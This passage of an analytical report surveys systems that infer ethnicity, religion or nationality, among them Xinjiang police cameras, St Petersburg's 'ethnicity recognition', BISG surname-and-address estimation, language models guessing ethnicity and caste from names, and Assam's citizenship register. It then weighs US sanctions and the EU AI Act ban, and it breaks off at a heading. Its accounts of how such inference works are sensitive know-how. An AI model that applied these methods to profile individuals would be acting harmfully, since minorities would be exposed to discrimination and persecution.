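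According to TechCentral, the app first identifies people by matching their faces to photo identification and cross-checking pictures on different documents. It adds information about each person's electricity and smartphone use, relationships, and political and religious affiliations. Healy describes another source, "wifi sniffers" that collect the identifiers of nearby phones so that police can link a phone to a person recorded on camera. The platform then flags people whose data count as suspicious. Officials investigate them, and police have detained some.

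The platform's errors differ from a face classifier's. A researcher can check whether a camera correctly labeled somebody Uyghur by asking the person or looking at their identity card, but there is no similar way to check whether unusual electricity use made somebody a threat, because police chose the signs of danger themselves. An innocent person can therefore be sent to a camp even if the platform identifies them correctly and has every fact about them right.

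Human Rights Watch considers many, perhaps all, of these practices contrary to Chinese law. It also found that the platform's basic design resembled that of systems police were planning and building elsewhere in China.

Some of the cameras that supply the platform are in places where officials have little need to guess who is passing. A $46 million Hikvision contract required face recognition cameras at the entrances of all 967 mosques in Moyu County. Others monitored detainees. The China Project reports that Ovalbek Turdakun, a Kyrgyz Christian detained for ten months, said guards watched his cell around the clock and used Hikvision cameras and loudspeakers to order prisoners to stay seated. Hikvision disputes any involvement in abuses and has said it has no control over how Xinjiang uses its technology. However, its contracts there included operating some of the systems for years, until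 2040 in the case of Pishan County.

### New purchases and text search

The most recent large study of purchases is Kondi (2026), in *Monitoring the Frontier*, a report by C4ADS, a research group in Washington. Kondi found that police bureaus were the main buyers of surveillance equipment in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, and were buying biometric technology that used AI. Hikvision and Uniview, both under US sanctions, were still major manufacturers of this equipment.

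The report is based on some 346,000 procurement records. Introvigne (2026), in *The Paper Trail of Repression*, explains that the team drew up 165 Chinese terms connected with digital surveillance and flagged any record containing at least two, because a single term might occur in an order for school computers. The search found 368 contracts in Xinjiang. Police bureaus were the main buyers, but they were the listed buyer in only 55 of these contracts, or 15 per cent, so other public bodies must have placed many of the orders.

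One of the terms in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) was "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm". The researchers chose terms in common use within the system, so the phrase is good evidence that officials or suppliers use this category. It does not show that anybody ordered such an alarm in 2025 or 2026. The Xinjiang records run only to April 2025, and Tatlow and Feng acknowledge that the most sensitive contracts may never appear on public websites.

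Hikvision and Huawei now ship cameras with vision and language models, according to The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, a summary of Financial Times reporting. The models make searches more flexible, so an officer can type "woman in a red hat" and get the matching clips. The upgrades followed a directive that China's public security minister issued in 2024 after a series of violent attacks. A police tender in Datong, in northern China, lists cameras that identify gender, posture and clothing.

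None of this reporting mentions ethnicity. But text search no longer depends on a fixed list of attributes, and general image models learn features that indicate ethnicity even when developers don't ask for them. An officer with such a system might be able to get results by typing SenseTime's example, the middle-aged Uyghur with sunglasses and a beard. It is unknown whether Hikvision's product would return results for such a query, or how often they would be correct.

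Other recent reports concern people police already know by name. In May 2026 DW described a police platform that tags certain foreign journalists as "trackable" and can alert officers as soon as the journalists enter a jurisdiction. Human Rights in China (HRIC 2026) reported on tools that estimate a person's "political risk" before the person has taken any public action.

### St Petersburg

The clearest recent case of ethnicity labels on street cameras comes from Russia. In February 2025 Oleg Kapitanov, who heads interethnic relations in the St Petersburg city government, announced that about 8,000 of the city's 102,000 cameras would get "ethnicity recognition". He said the system would help prevent "ethnic enclaves" and social tension. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that the city paid 38.4 million roubles for the software licence, about 4,800 roubles a camera, but could not identify the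 vendor. Meduza's *Officials in St. Petersburg are about to equip surveillance cameras* (2025) reported warnings from human rights advocates that the system would fuel xenophobia, and doubts about how it would work.

By August, about 50,000 cameras had the function, according to The Insider. An official named Nikonov said it could recognise people from the Caucasus, Central Asia and East Asia, as well as Europeans and people of African descent.

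Unlike the Chinese cameras, this system does not predict an entry on an identity card, because Russia dropped the Soviet-era ethnicity entry from its internal passports in 1997. The categories also do not show who is a migrant. People from Dagestan and Chechnya, in the Caucasus, are Russian citizens, while a Belarusian labourer would presumably count as "European".

Officials have described the system's purpose differently. In www1.ru's *Cameras in St. Petersburg Learn to Recognize Up to Six Types* (2025), Kapitanov calls it a statistical tool, and the city's information technology committee says it will help forecast how much security mass events need. Nikonov spoke of crime-solving statistics that the city would compile at the end of the year.

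A system can be adequate for counting groups and still be poor at labelling individuals. Suppose it is right about 90 per cent of each group and labels 18 per cent of passers-by "Central Asian". A statistician who knows those error rates can calculate the true share as (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 10 per cent. But half the people with the label would still be wrongly labelled, and an officer who stopped them could not tell which. The correction also requires error rates measured on the city's own streets, and as of August 2025 the city had published no results.

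### Face recognition in the United States and Britain

Police in the United States and Britain mostly use software that tries to identify a person by name. US immigration agents can point a phone app called Mobile Fortify at a person to search several government databases for a matching face. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes how agents used the app in Minnesota in early 2026, during a campaign that the city of Minneapolis estimates led to 4,000 arrests.

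The app does not need an ethnicity label because the agent decides whom to scan. If agents pick people who look Somali or Latino, they make the ethnic judgement before the software starts, and no accuracy test of the app would detect it. Gurmu and colleagues argue that the uneven racial effects of such tools often escape scrutiny. Their article is an opinion piece, and proving the point would require a record of everyone the agents scanned, including those they let go.

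Police in south Wales have used a phone app that works in a similar way, and live cameras that compare the face of everyone who walks past with a watchlist of particular people. Officers choose where to use the cameras and whom to put on the list, and the system is supposed to discard faces that do not match. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live cameras unlawfully. The judges held that officers had too much discretion over both choices, and that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

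So the software can treat groups differently without labelling them, for instance by mistaking Black passers-by for people on the list more often than white ones. Interest in ethnic labels also extends beyond China and Russia. Caitlin Bishop of the campaign group Privacy International told Asher-Schapiro that police in New York, Italy and New Zealand had sought tools to filter faces by race or ethnicity, though she considered China's approach unmatched in scale and centralisation.

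## 2009 to 2026: Inferring ethnicity from names, family records and speech

Names and addresses are often enough to estimate a person's ethnicity. Lenders, tax offices and election officials hold them for millions of people they have never seen, whereas a police camera can label only the people who pass it.

### Surname and address

The usual method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. According to *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023), the RAND Corporation, a research institute, developed the standard version in 2009. US regulators and researchers use it to look for discrimination, for example in lending, when records do not include race. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) notes that data on race are often missing or restricted by law.

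BISG combines two census tables. One gives the share of people with each surname who belong to each of six groups: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, and multiracial. The other gives the share of each group that lives in each area. The rule is

P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(place | group).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The analyst calculates the product for every group, then divides each product by the sum of them all so that the results add up to 1.

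Suppose that 40 per cent of people with a certain surname belong to a minority, and that 2 per cent of the minority and 0.5 per cent of everyone else live in a certain district. Multiplying the shares gives 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 for the minority and 0.6 × 0.005 = 0.003 for everyone else. The probability that a person with that surname in that district belongs to the minority is therefore 0.008/(0.008 + 0.003), or about 73 per cent.

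The 2 per cent is the share of the country's minority that lives in the district. If the minority makes up 10 million of the country's 100 million people, the district has 200,000 minority residents and 450,000 others, so the minority is 31 per cent of its population. Neither the surname nor the district alone makes it likely that a person belongs to the minority, but each raises the probability far above the national 10 per cent, and together they make it likely.

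The result depends heavily on where the person lives:

| Share of the minority living in the district | Share of everyone else living there | Probability for the same surname |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 73% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 40% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 12% |

The estimate thus classes a minority family that moves to a mostly White suburb as White. *STRATA* (2025), a paper on fair lending and housing, cites research that found BISG often mislabels minority residents of affluent neighbourhoods as White.

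The multiplication resembles the one in the Essen-Möller formula, but the starting probability comes from the surname, whereas the Viennese experts fixed it at one half. It needs a similar assumption, that surname and place are independent within each group. That assumption is false for a category like "Asian", since people named Nguyen and people named Patel tend to live in different places. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) adjusted the estimates to fit voter files and reduced the average error in Florida in 2020 from 10 to 4 per cent, and in North Carolina from 7 to 3 per cent.

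The tables also have gaps. The surname table's 162,254 names cover about 90 per cent of the population. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out that the missing names are disproportionately minority surnames, because these are rarer, and that the census often undercounts minorities. The errors therefore affect some groups more than others.

### Errors by group

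BISG's overall error rate on Florida's voter file is 15.1 per cent, according to *STRATA*. That low rate mainly reflects its accuracy on White voters, who are the majority there. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) instead sampled 2,500 voters from each of four groups (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian) in both Florida and North Carolina. Voters in both states report their own race when they register, so these labels are better than those in most face datasets, which strangers assign. On these samples, BISG was right only 68.2 per cent of the time in Florida and 68.9 per cent in North Carolina.

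Dasanaike also tested six language models that had no special training for the task, giving them a name, a county and a list of categories. Google's Gemini 3 Flash performed best.

| Share correctly classified | BISG, Florida | Gemini, Florida | BISG, North Carolina | Gemini, North Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 86.8% | 88.4% | 85.0% | 84.4% |
| Black | 48.8% | 81.7% | 53.1% | 80.0% |
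| Hispanic | 88.8% | 92.3% | 77.0% | 84.9% |
| Asian | 48.5% | 72.8% | 60.5% | 84.5% |

BISG missed half of the Black voters in Florida because Black and White Americans share many surnames. Gemini could also use first names. Its score in Florida fell from 83.8 to 76.0 per cent without them, but by only one point when the county was left out. Language models are not always better than BISG, as the weakest one, GLM-4.7-Flash, scored 62.3 per cent.

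North Carolina puts its voter file online, so the models might have seen it in training. Dasanaike thinks they are less likely to have seen Florida's, which people must formally request. The results for the two states were similar.

Language models can also infer categories for which no census table exists. Lebanon's voter rolls record each person's religious sect, and Dasanaike tested Gemini on 500 voters from each of seven sects. It was right 64.3 per cent of the time, against 14 per cent for guessing. It recognised 97 per cent of Armenian Orthodox voters and 86 per cent of Shia voters, but only 12 per cent of Roman Catholics, which is below chance. Roman Catholics' names presumably look like those of other Christians.

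In India the result depended on the region. In land records from Bihar, where many surnames show caste, Gemini identified 97 per cent of the people from the Scheduled Castes, the official term for the historically oppressed Dalit communities. Among elected village heads in Rajasthan it identified 48 per cent. Each figure is based on only 75 people. Gemini also identified 129 of 130 members of parliament from reserved seats as members of Scheduled Castes or Scheduled Tribes, but this is weak evidence that it can infer caste or tribe from names, because it may have recognised the individual politicians.

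*ℓBISG* (Chasalow, 2026) keeps BISG's use of geography but replaces the table of name frequencies with lists of names typical of a group, some of them written by language models. It can therefore cover small ethnic groups and countries whose census publishes no surname table.

### Counting people and listing them

Like the St Petersburg cameras, BISG is better at estimating the size of a group than at identifying its members. If 100 people each have a 73 per cent probability of belonging to a minority, about 73 of them do, but the estimates do not show which ones.

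An auditor checking whether a bank rejects Black applicants more often than White ones needs counts for each group, not the race of any particular applicant. Errors in the labels can still distort the result. Suppose the bank rejects 20 per cent of Black and 10 per cent of White applicants. If 80 per cent of the people labelled Black are Black, and 90 per cent of those labelled White are White, the auditor will find rejection rates of 18 and 11 per cent, a gap of 7 points instead of 10. *STRATA* describes a 2026 preprint which found that a gap can shrink in this way even when overall accuracy is high. The errors may also exaggerate a gap, since the people BISG labels Black are more likely to live in poorer neighbourhoods than Black applicants in general.

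*Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) proposes a way for auditors to measure bias with BISG estimates while protecting people's privacy. But this safeguard applies only to organisations that adopt it. Dasanaike obtained complete voter rolls for Uganda, Nepal, Armenia, Chile and Costa Rica from public websites and online archives, and found that a small model trained on a larger one's answers can outperform BISG while running on a local computer at no cost.

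Dasanaike presents this as a way round obstacles to research, such as France's ban on collecting racial and ethnic data or Turkey's political reluctance to collect it. But the lack of such data may protect members of minorities. A state that already records ethnicity, as China does, gains little from guessing it from names, so the new risk is greatest where the state has no such record and somebody wants one.

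Forbidding BISG would not remove the risk, because the census tables are public and language models can infer ethnicity without them. It would mostly hinder people looking for discrimination. A rule against storing or acting on estimates about individuals would interfere much less with audits.

### Nationality in a Dutch risk score

A government can also disadvantage an ethnic group without estimating anybody's ethnicity. The Dutch tax authorities used a risk classification model that scored childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Civil servants then made extra checks on the parents the model selected.

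Dutch News' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reported on an Amnesty International investigation, which found that one of the model's inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". According to Amnesty, applicants without Dutch nationality received higher scores. Its report, *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), uses the term *proxy* to explain the wider problem. A proxy is a feature correlated with something else, as a postcode may be with nationality or ethnicity.

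Citizenship is a rough proxy for ethnicity. The citizenship field would record a Belgian living in Utrecht as a "no" and a Dutch citizen whose parents came from Morocco as a "yes", so the effect on ethnic groups has to be measured separately. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights did this by analysing all childcare benefit applications in 2014 and 2018. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports the Institute's finding that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely to be selected for supervision as parents of Dutch descent. This figure covers the authority's whole approach, so the citizenship field may explain only part of the difference.

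In *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), Amnesty wrote that the authorities had falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, most of them from low-income families and disproportionately many from ethnic minorities. The scandal brought down the Dutch government.

Deleting the citizenship field would remove the most obvious proxy but leave others, such as the postcode, which is one of the two inputs to BISG. The best argument for BISG and similar methods is that testing whether the remaining model still disadvantages a group requires knowing or estimating who belongs to it. The issue is still open in the Netherlands. NL Times reported that a commission called in May 2026 for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

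### Assam's citizenship register

The closest modern counterpart to the German proof of ancestry is the National Register of Citizens in Assam, a state in north-east India that borders Bangladesh. The register tested citizenship, not ethnicity or religion. To be listed, residents had to prove that they or an ancestor had been in India by midnight on 24 March 1971.

The date comes from the Assam Accord of August 1985, which followed a campaign that students had begun in 1979 against migration from Bangladesh. The Supreme Court supervised the work, and Prateek Hajela, a civil servant with an engineering degree, ran it from September 2013.

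#### Old records and a searchable database

The evidence was a set of old lists that the project called "legacy data": the state's first citizenship register, from 1951, and the electoral rolls up to the cut-off date. The lists, many of them handwritten and faded, were kept in lockers at district offices. Assam had eight districts in 1951 and 27 by 2014, so people might not have known which office to ask. Hajela's *National Register Of Citizens In Assam* (2016), an article in the government magazine *Informatics*, puts the archive at 626,000 pages and 20.1 million records. Staff photographed the pages, typed in the records and gave each one a unique code.

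The Hindu's *National Register of Citizens update, or a dance of data* describes how a local firm, Bohniman Systems, made the records searchable. Its software converted names from Assamese and Bengali script into English and found all similar-sounding names, since most people did not know how an official had spelled their grandfather's name. People in Assam could look up their ancestors online or at one of 2,500 service centres, whereas a German clerk in the 1930s had to write to one parish after another.

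Between June and August 2015, families handed in 6.8 million forms covering some 33 million people, along with 66 million documents. About 95 per cent of applicants used the legacy data. Officials visited every household and sent the documents to the offices that had issued them to be checked.

#### Matching family trees

A genuine old record was no proof that an applicant descended from the person named in it. Because the database was public, anybody could pick a suitable stranger from the 1951 register and obtain papers to show a relationship. Hajela's staff tried to detect this by comparing family trees:

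1. The applicant gave the code of an ancestor's record and documents that linked the generations.
2. The computer listed everyone who had used the same code.
3. Each family had already declared its members on a separate form, including siblings, nephews and nieces.
4. Officials compared the two lists and called people together in one place if they did not match.

In a 2018 Frontline interview, *Citizenship eligibility is not family-based*, Hajela said the method had exposed a "fair number" of impostors who had authentic documents with false contents, but he gave no count. Mismatches can also have innocent causes, such as a family forgetting to list a relative, so their number alone would not show how many people had lied.

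Hajela stressed that each person had to qualify individually. A wife could not qualify through marriage and had to prove descent from her own parents, so one family could include both citizens and excluded people. Married women who could not otherwise show a link to their parents often relied on a certificate from a village council secretary. The Supreme Court accepted these certificates only after "exhaustive verification", in which officials had to confirm that the certificate was genuine and that the relationship it described was real. Critics said the draft register left out many of these women.

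Under one rule, people were ineligible if election officials had marked them as doubtful voters or if they had a case pending before a *Foreigners Tribunal*, one of the bodies in Assam that decide whether a person is a foreigner. Their descendants were also ineligible.

#### The result of 2019

The draft register left out about 4 million people. The final list of 31 August 2019 had 31,121,004 names and left out 1,906,657 applicants, according to The Assam Tribune's *Final NRC published, 19 lakh excluded*. That is 5.8 per cent of applicants. The number excluded had halved in about a year, even though officials removed a further 102,462 people in June 2019. Most of those added later had been left out of the draft by mistake or because their first papers were insufficient.

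The excluded total includes people who never filed a claim after the draft left them out, so it does not show how many of those excluded are foreigners.

Seven years later, nobody excluded from the register can challenge their exclusion. They are supposed to appeal to a Foreigners Tribunal, but that requires a rejection slip, and the authorities have issued none. OrissaPOST's *Centre tells SC rejection slips for 19 lakh excluded from Assam NRC* (2026) explains why in a report on an affidavit from the Registrar General of India, who has to publish the final register. The state coordinator says that slips can go out only after publication. The Registrar General cannot publish without the coordinator's data, and the coordinator is still working on a security system for the data. The Supreme Court ordered that system on 13 August 2019, according to a written government reply of July, Assam Legislative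 Assembly's *Unstarred Question No. 428* (2026).

People on the register have not received certificates either. Roy's *NRC Assam* reports that the Supreme Court agreed in July 2026 to consider a petition from a Muslim organisation, the Assam State Jamiat Ulama-e-Hind, which wants certificates for people on the register and appeals for those left off it. On 17 November the court also admitted a petition from the All Assam Students' Union to have the whole register re-examined. The Sentinel's *Supreme Court Admits AASU's Plea for Error-Free NRC* quotes the union's complaint that the register left out too few people. The state government earlier asked to recheck 20 per cent of the names in border areas and 10 per cent elsewhere, and now it too wants a complete revision.

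#### The tribunals

Meanwhile, the tribunals have been deciding other cases, which come from the police and the lists of doubtful voters. The government told the state assembly that by July 2026 the tribunals had declared 172,673 people foreigners and had 73,759 cases pending, according to Global Voices' *Citizenship in limbo* (2026). Outlook India's *CAA in Assam out of 70 applicants only 6 granted citizenship* reports that 31,786 people have been deported.

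Indian law requires a person suspected of being a foreigner to prove otherwise, and a tribunal can decide the case in their absence if they do not appear. *Unmaking Citizens* (Bhat, Gupta and Gopujkar, 2025) studied 1,193 petitions to the state's High Court against tribunal orders from 2009 to 2019. According to *When citizenship is denied without a hearing*, an account of the report on the Indian legal news site Article 14, 556 of these orders, or nearly 47 per cent, were made in the person's absence. The share among all tribunal decisions could be lower, because people who lost without a hearing may have been especially likely to petition, but 556 such cases would be a serious failure whatever the overall share.

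In July 2026 the Supreme Court tightened the rules for declaring people foreigners in their absence. According to Supreme Court Observer's summary of the judgment, *Ex-Parte Declarations by Foreigners Tribunal* (2026), a tribunal must be satisfied that the absent person received notice and learned the main grounds of the allegation, and that the material supports the conclusion.

Hindustan Times' *Assam tribunal declares 5 family members Indians; categorises 6th ‘Streamline Foreigner’* (2026) reports how a second hearing changed the status of all six members of a family. A May 2022 ruling had declared them foreigners. In November 2026 a tribunal found that five of them were Indian and put the sixth in a category for people who came from East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, between 1966 and the cut-off date. People in this category can stay but lose the vote for ten years.

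#### Why critics see an ethnic or religious effect

The cut-off date applies to everyone and the form did not test religion, but the campaign behind the register was directed at migrants from Bangladesh, most of whom are Bengali-speaking Muslims. Indian citizens who share their language and religion are therefore the most likely to face suspicion. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) criticises the wider policy, arguing that responses to migration in Assam have encouraged communal confrontation and taken rights from citizens.

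The Citizenship (Amendment) Act of 2019 offers citizenship to Hindu, Sikh, Buddhist, Jain, Parsi and Christian migrants who came from Bangladesh, Pakistan or Afghanistan by the end of 2014, but not to Muslims. A Hindu who lacks a document from before 1971 may therefore have a route to citizenship that a Muslim neighbour without one does not.

That route has hardly been used in Assam. By July 2026 only 70 people had applied and six had become citizens. Global Voices reports that many people who could have benefited were already contesting their status before the tribunals, and applying under the Act would have undercut their claim that they were Indian all along. This also shows that many non-Muslims have been brought before the tribunals. The official totals for the register are not broken down by religion, so they cannot show how unequal its effect was. The inequality in the 2019 Act, by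 contrast, is explicit in its text.

### Flags in the voter roll

In 2025 India's Election Commission also relied on ancestry when it began a "Special Intensive Revision" of the electoral rolls in several states. In West Bengal, officials linked voters to the 2002 roll by their own names or through a parent or other relative. The Commission calls this "progeny mapping". Software then flagged links that looked wrong as "logical discrepancies".

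*ECI's software branded 3.66 crore voters as suspects*, by the Indian investigative journalism group The Reporters' Collective, found that the software had flagged 13.1 million voters in West Bengal and 23.5 million in Madhya Pradesh, or 17 and 41 per cent of all voters there. It also found that the Election Commission had not tested the software or given written instructions for it. The Commission's own count for West Bengal fell from 13.6 million to 9.1 million as officials worked through the cases, according to The Free Press Journal's *Election Commission Of India Gives Breakup Of 91.46 Lakh 'Logical Discrepancy' Cases*.

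The main reasons for a flag were a mismatched name, an implausible age difference between parent and child, and too many voters linked to one parent. The Commission defended the checks in an affidavit to the Supreme Court, according to a press report in the library of the Kerala Law Academy (2026). It said that two voters each had more than 200 people linked to them as children, seven had more than 100, and another twenty had more than 40.

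Those links are certainly wrong, but these 29 parents would account for only a few thousand of the millions of flagged voters. Most flags had more ordinary causes. The state broadcaster's News On AIR reported in *Massive Irregularities Found in 2002 West Bengal Voter List During SIR* (2025) that the father's name was wrong or did not match for 8.5 million voters. An old clerical error or a different spelling could cause this. The Commission also set its threshold for suspicious families at six children, and many real families are that large.

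Article 14's *In West Bengal, Errors, Opacity & A Skew Against Muslim Voters* describes a voter named Priyadarshinee, whose surname differs from her parents'. A local election officer guessed that this was why the system had flagged her. She was still waiting to learn whether she would stay on the roll.

Officials summoned flagged voters rather than removing them immediately. They were supposed to consider each case before sending a notice, but The Reporters' Collective's *ECI misled the SC on SIR in West Bengal* found that they printed the notices in bulk and signed them because of the deadlines. Prabal's *SIR row*, published in a newspaper associated with the opposition Congress party, reported that the Commission also admitted that a technical glitch had marked some voters as "unmapped" after officials had linked them.

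The software did not label anyone by religion or ethnicity, but critics say its rules had an unequal effect. Article 14 alleges a skew against Muslims, and The Wire's *Who gets flagged as illogical* argues from district figures that the rules penalise the family patterns of particular communities. A rule about six children mainly affects groups with larger families. But district figures cannot show how many Muslims the software flagged, because a district with many Muslims also has other residents, and its old records may be worse for everybody. Finding out would require knowing each voter's religion and whether the software flagged them. Nobody outside the Commission has the full list of flags, and a critic would have to estimate religion from names, as Dasanaike did.

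### Listening for Bangladeshis

The Indian state of Maharashtra, which includes Mumbai, plans to screen people by their speech. Gupta (2026), in *Maharashtra, IIT Bombay Plans AI-Based Language Tool To Flag Suspected Bangladeshi Nationals*, describes a 30-million-rupee project with the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. The tool would analyse speech patterns, tone and choice of words to find undocumented Bangladeshis and Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people from Myanmar. Police would use it for initial screening. In January 2026 the chief minister, Devendra Fadnavis, said the tool was about 60 per cent reliable.

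A coin toss would be right half the time. Suppose the figure means that the tool correctly identifies 60 per cent of Bangladeshis and 60 per cent of Indians, and that the police test 1,000 Bengali-speaking workers, 100 from Bangladesh and 900 from India. The tool would flag 60 Bangladeshis and 360 Indians as Bangladeshi, so six out of seven people flagged would be Indian.

More training data could help the tool recognise accents more accurately, but experts who spoke to Scroll, an Indian news site, consider the approach itself flawed. They said that accent depends on geography, not religion, and expected the tool to increase harassment of working-class Bengali speakers. Bengali is the main language on both sides of the India–Bangladesh border. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Citizenship at the Altar of Algorithms* argues from a legal perspective that this shared linguistic heritage makes it unsound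 to infer nationality from speech.

The objection is convincing. At best, a perfect tool could tell the region where somebody learned to speak, but dialects do not follow the national border. A man from an Indian village near the border may sound like his neighbours across it, and an Indian citizen whose parents fled from East Pakistan may have learned their accent at home.

Scroll could not find out how the developers were dealing with this. IIT Bombay's spokesperson refused to answer questions, and the state's technology minister said he did not know the details. In *India Is Using AI to Police Identity and Expel Minorities*, Maitra (2026) calls the tool linguistic profiling and says it conflicts with the international convention against racial discrimination.

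Police are to check the documents of anyone the tool flags, which should catch some of the errors. But a Bengali labourer from an Indian village would have to prove his nationality 2,000 kilometres from home because of how he speaks, while police would not question a Marathi-speaking colleague with no papers.

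## 2019 to 2026: Sanctions, bans and their gaps

In October 2019, six months after the New York Times reported that Chinese police were using cameras to pick out Uyghurs, the US government restricted exports to Xinjiang's police and to the main Chinese surveillance companies. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned some kinds of ethnicity inference on its territory. Neither measure applies to a speech test in Mumbai or a street camera in St Petersburg.

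### US export restrictions

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) put 28 Chinese organisations on a US list of foreign bodies, and exporters need a licence to supply them with American goods. Twenty were police bodies: Xinjiang's regional public security bureau, 18 bureaus under it and the Xinjiang Police College. The other eight were companies, including Hikvision, Dahua, Megvii, SenseTime and iFlytek, which makes voice recognition software. The Bureau said it listed them for their part in mass detention and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

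The restriction covers all hardware, software and technology that fall under US export law. Officials refuse licences by default, except for a few kinds of goods, such as protection against chemical or biological agents, which they consider case by case. A committee of government departments can add a company to the list by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so a single department can block a removal.

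Later additions followed the same pattern. In 2020 the government added the face recognition company CloudWalk and the forensic institute of China's Ministry of Public Security. It added five Hikvision subsidiaries in Xinjiang in March 2023 and Uniview in December 2024.

The 2019 rule had gaps from the start. All 20 police bodies it covered are in Xinjiang, but the twelve tenders for Uyghur recognition came from buyers elsewhere in China. The rule did not restrict direct sales to those buyers. It also can't stop a Chinese camera maker from using Chinese parts. US export law generally doesn't cover software that anyone can download, so a company could build an ethnicity filter on an openly published image model without an export licence.

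There is little evidence that the restrictions changed what Chinese police could buy. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had described a narrower aim, keeping American technology from being used to repress minorities, according to Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang*. One early effect was on research. WorldECR's *News 11 October 2019* relayed a Bloomberg report that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was reviewing a joint project with SenseTime because of the listing. Hikvision deleted its page advertising Uyghur detection a month later, but IPVM had just asked about the page, so the listing may have had nothing to do with it.

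Three years after the listing, a county in Hainan could still buy Hikvision equipment with Uyghur detection, and The China Project reported that the company's Uyghur-tracking cameras used chips from Nvidia, a US firm. This shows that the rule had not cut the product off from American parts, although the chips may have come from old stock or a reseller without anyone breaking the rule. In 2026 Kondi still found Hikvision and Uniview among the major suppliers to Chinese police. The restrictions may have raised the price or lowered the quality of their products, but nobody has measured this.

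### What the EU bans

Article 5(1)(g) of the EU's AI Act forbids anyone, not just particular companies, to market, put into service or use certain "biometric categorisation systems" in the EU. A company that breaks an Article 5 ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Each member state decides how far such fines apply to its own public authorities.

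The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide the ban into five conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Somebody markets, puts into service or uses an AI system.
2. The system is a biometric categorisation system.
3. It categorises people individually.
4. It does so from their biometric data.
5. Its purpose is to infer a trait on a fixed list: race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, membership of a trade union, sexual orientation or sex life.

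Biometric data here means data produced by technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The Commission counts the face, the voice, DNA, gait and typing rhythm, but not clothes or accessories, so a program that looks for headscarves or crosses is outside the ban. The ban also exempts a feature that is inseparable from another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. An online shop may analyse a customer's face to show how glasses would look, but a social network may not infer users' politics from their photographs to sell advertising, because advertising does not technically require it.

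A system can categorise people individually without knowing who they are. The Commission's guidelines give the example of software that counts demographics by estimating each person's age, gender and ethnicity from bodily features. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* places such software outside the ban. Under the guidelines, however, St Petersburg's description of its cameras as a statistical tool would not be a defence in the EU if the software labelled each passer-by before adding up the totals.

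#### Does "race" include ethnic origin?

The list of traits contains "race" but not "ethnic origin", although EU data protection law names both. A company selling a classifier with the outputs "Han" and "Uyghur" could argue that lawmakers left ethnic origin out deliberately. It could add that the Act treats biometric categorisation by other protected traits as "high-risk", which imposes duties but not a ban, so ethnicity would still be regulated under a narrow reading of "race".

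The case for a broad reading is stronger. The EU's directive on racial equality, adopted in 2000, rejects theories that separate human races exist. If races are not biological units, "race" in the AI Act can only mean a group that other people treat as a race, and Uyghurs and Roma fit that description as well as "white" people do. The UN convention on racial discrimination, which all EU states have joined, also covers distinctions by ethnic origin. A narrow reading would have the odd result of banning a camera that outputs "Asian" while allowing one that outputs "Uyghur". The guidelines leave the question open and are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle it.

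A different loophole may be easier to use. According to the Commission, a system that infers race from a voice is illegal, but one that sorts people by skin or eye colour is not. Dahua's consumer software had a filter with the values "yellow", "black" and "white". Its maker could call these skin colours, although "yellow" in this sense means a race. The Future of Privacy Forum raises the same difficulty about systems that avoid naming a sensitive trait but allow a similar result. A court would have to look at how the buyer uses the labels, because labels are easy to rename.

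#### The last clause

The ban does not cover "any labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets" or "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". On a wide reading, the second phrase is a separate exception that lets police categorise anyone's biometric data, even in real time. On a narrow reading, police get the same exception as everyone else, for datasets they already hold lawfully.

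The Act's own explanation, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 30*, supports the narrow reading. It refers to lawfully acquired datasets and gives the example of sorting images by hair or eye colour. The Commission also describes the exception as one for datasets. It gives the example of police investigators, who may sort suspected child abuse images by features such as age, eye colour, scars or the shape of an abuser's hands to identify victims and suspects. None of its police examples involves sorting people by race.

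The wording of Article 5(1)(g) is still poor. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compared formal versions of the law written by two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They agreed on the article's main structure but not on its exception, which applies only if all its conditions hold in Claude's version and if any one holds in Gemini's. Disagreement between two models is weak evidence about the law, but it concerns the same clause that gives human readers trouble. The ambiguity also has a political history, as member states succeeded in keeping a strong law-enforcement exception for biometric systems, according to *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024). Separately, the whole Act excludes national security, which Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* identified as a concern before the bans took effect.

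### Four test cases

Suppose that somebody in the EU used each of the following methods.

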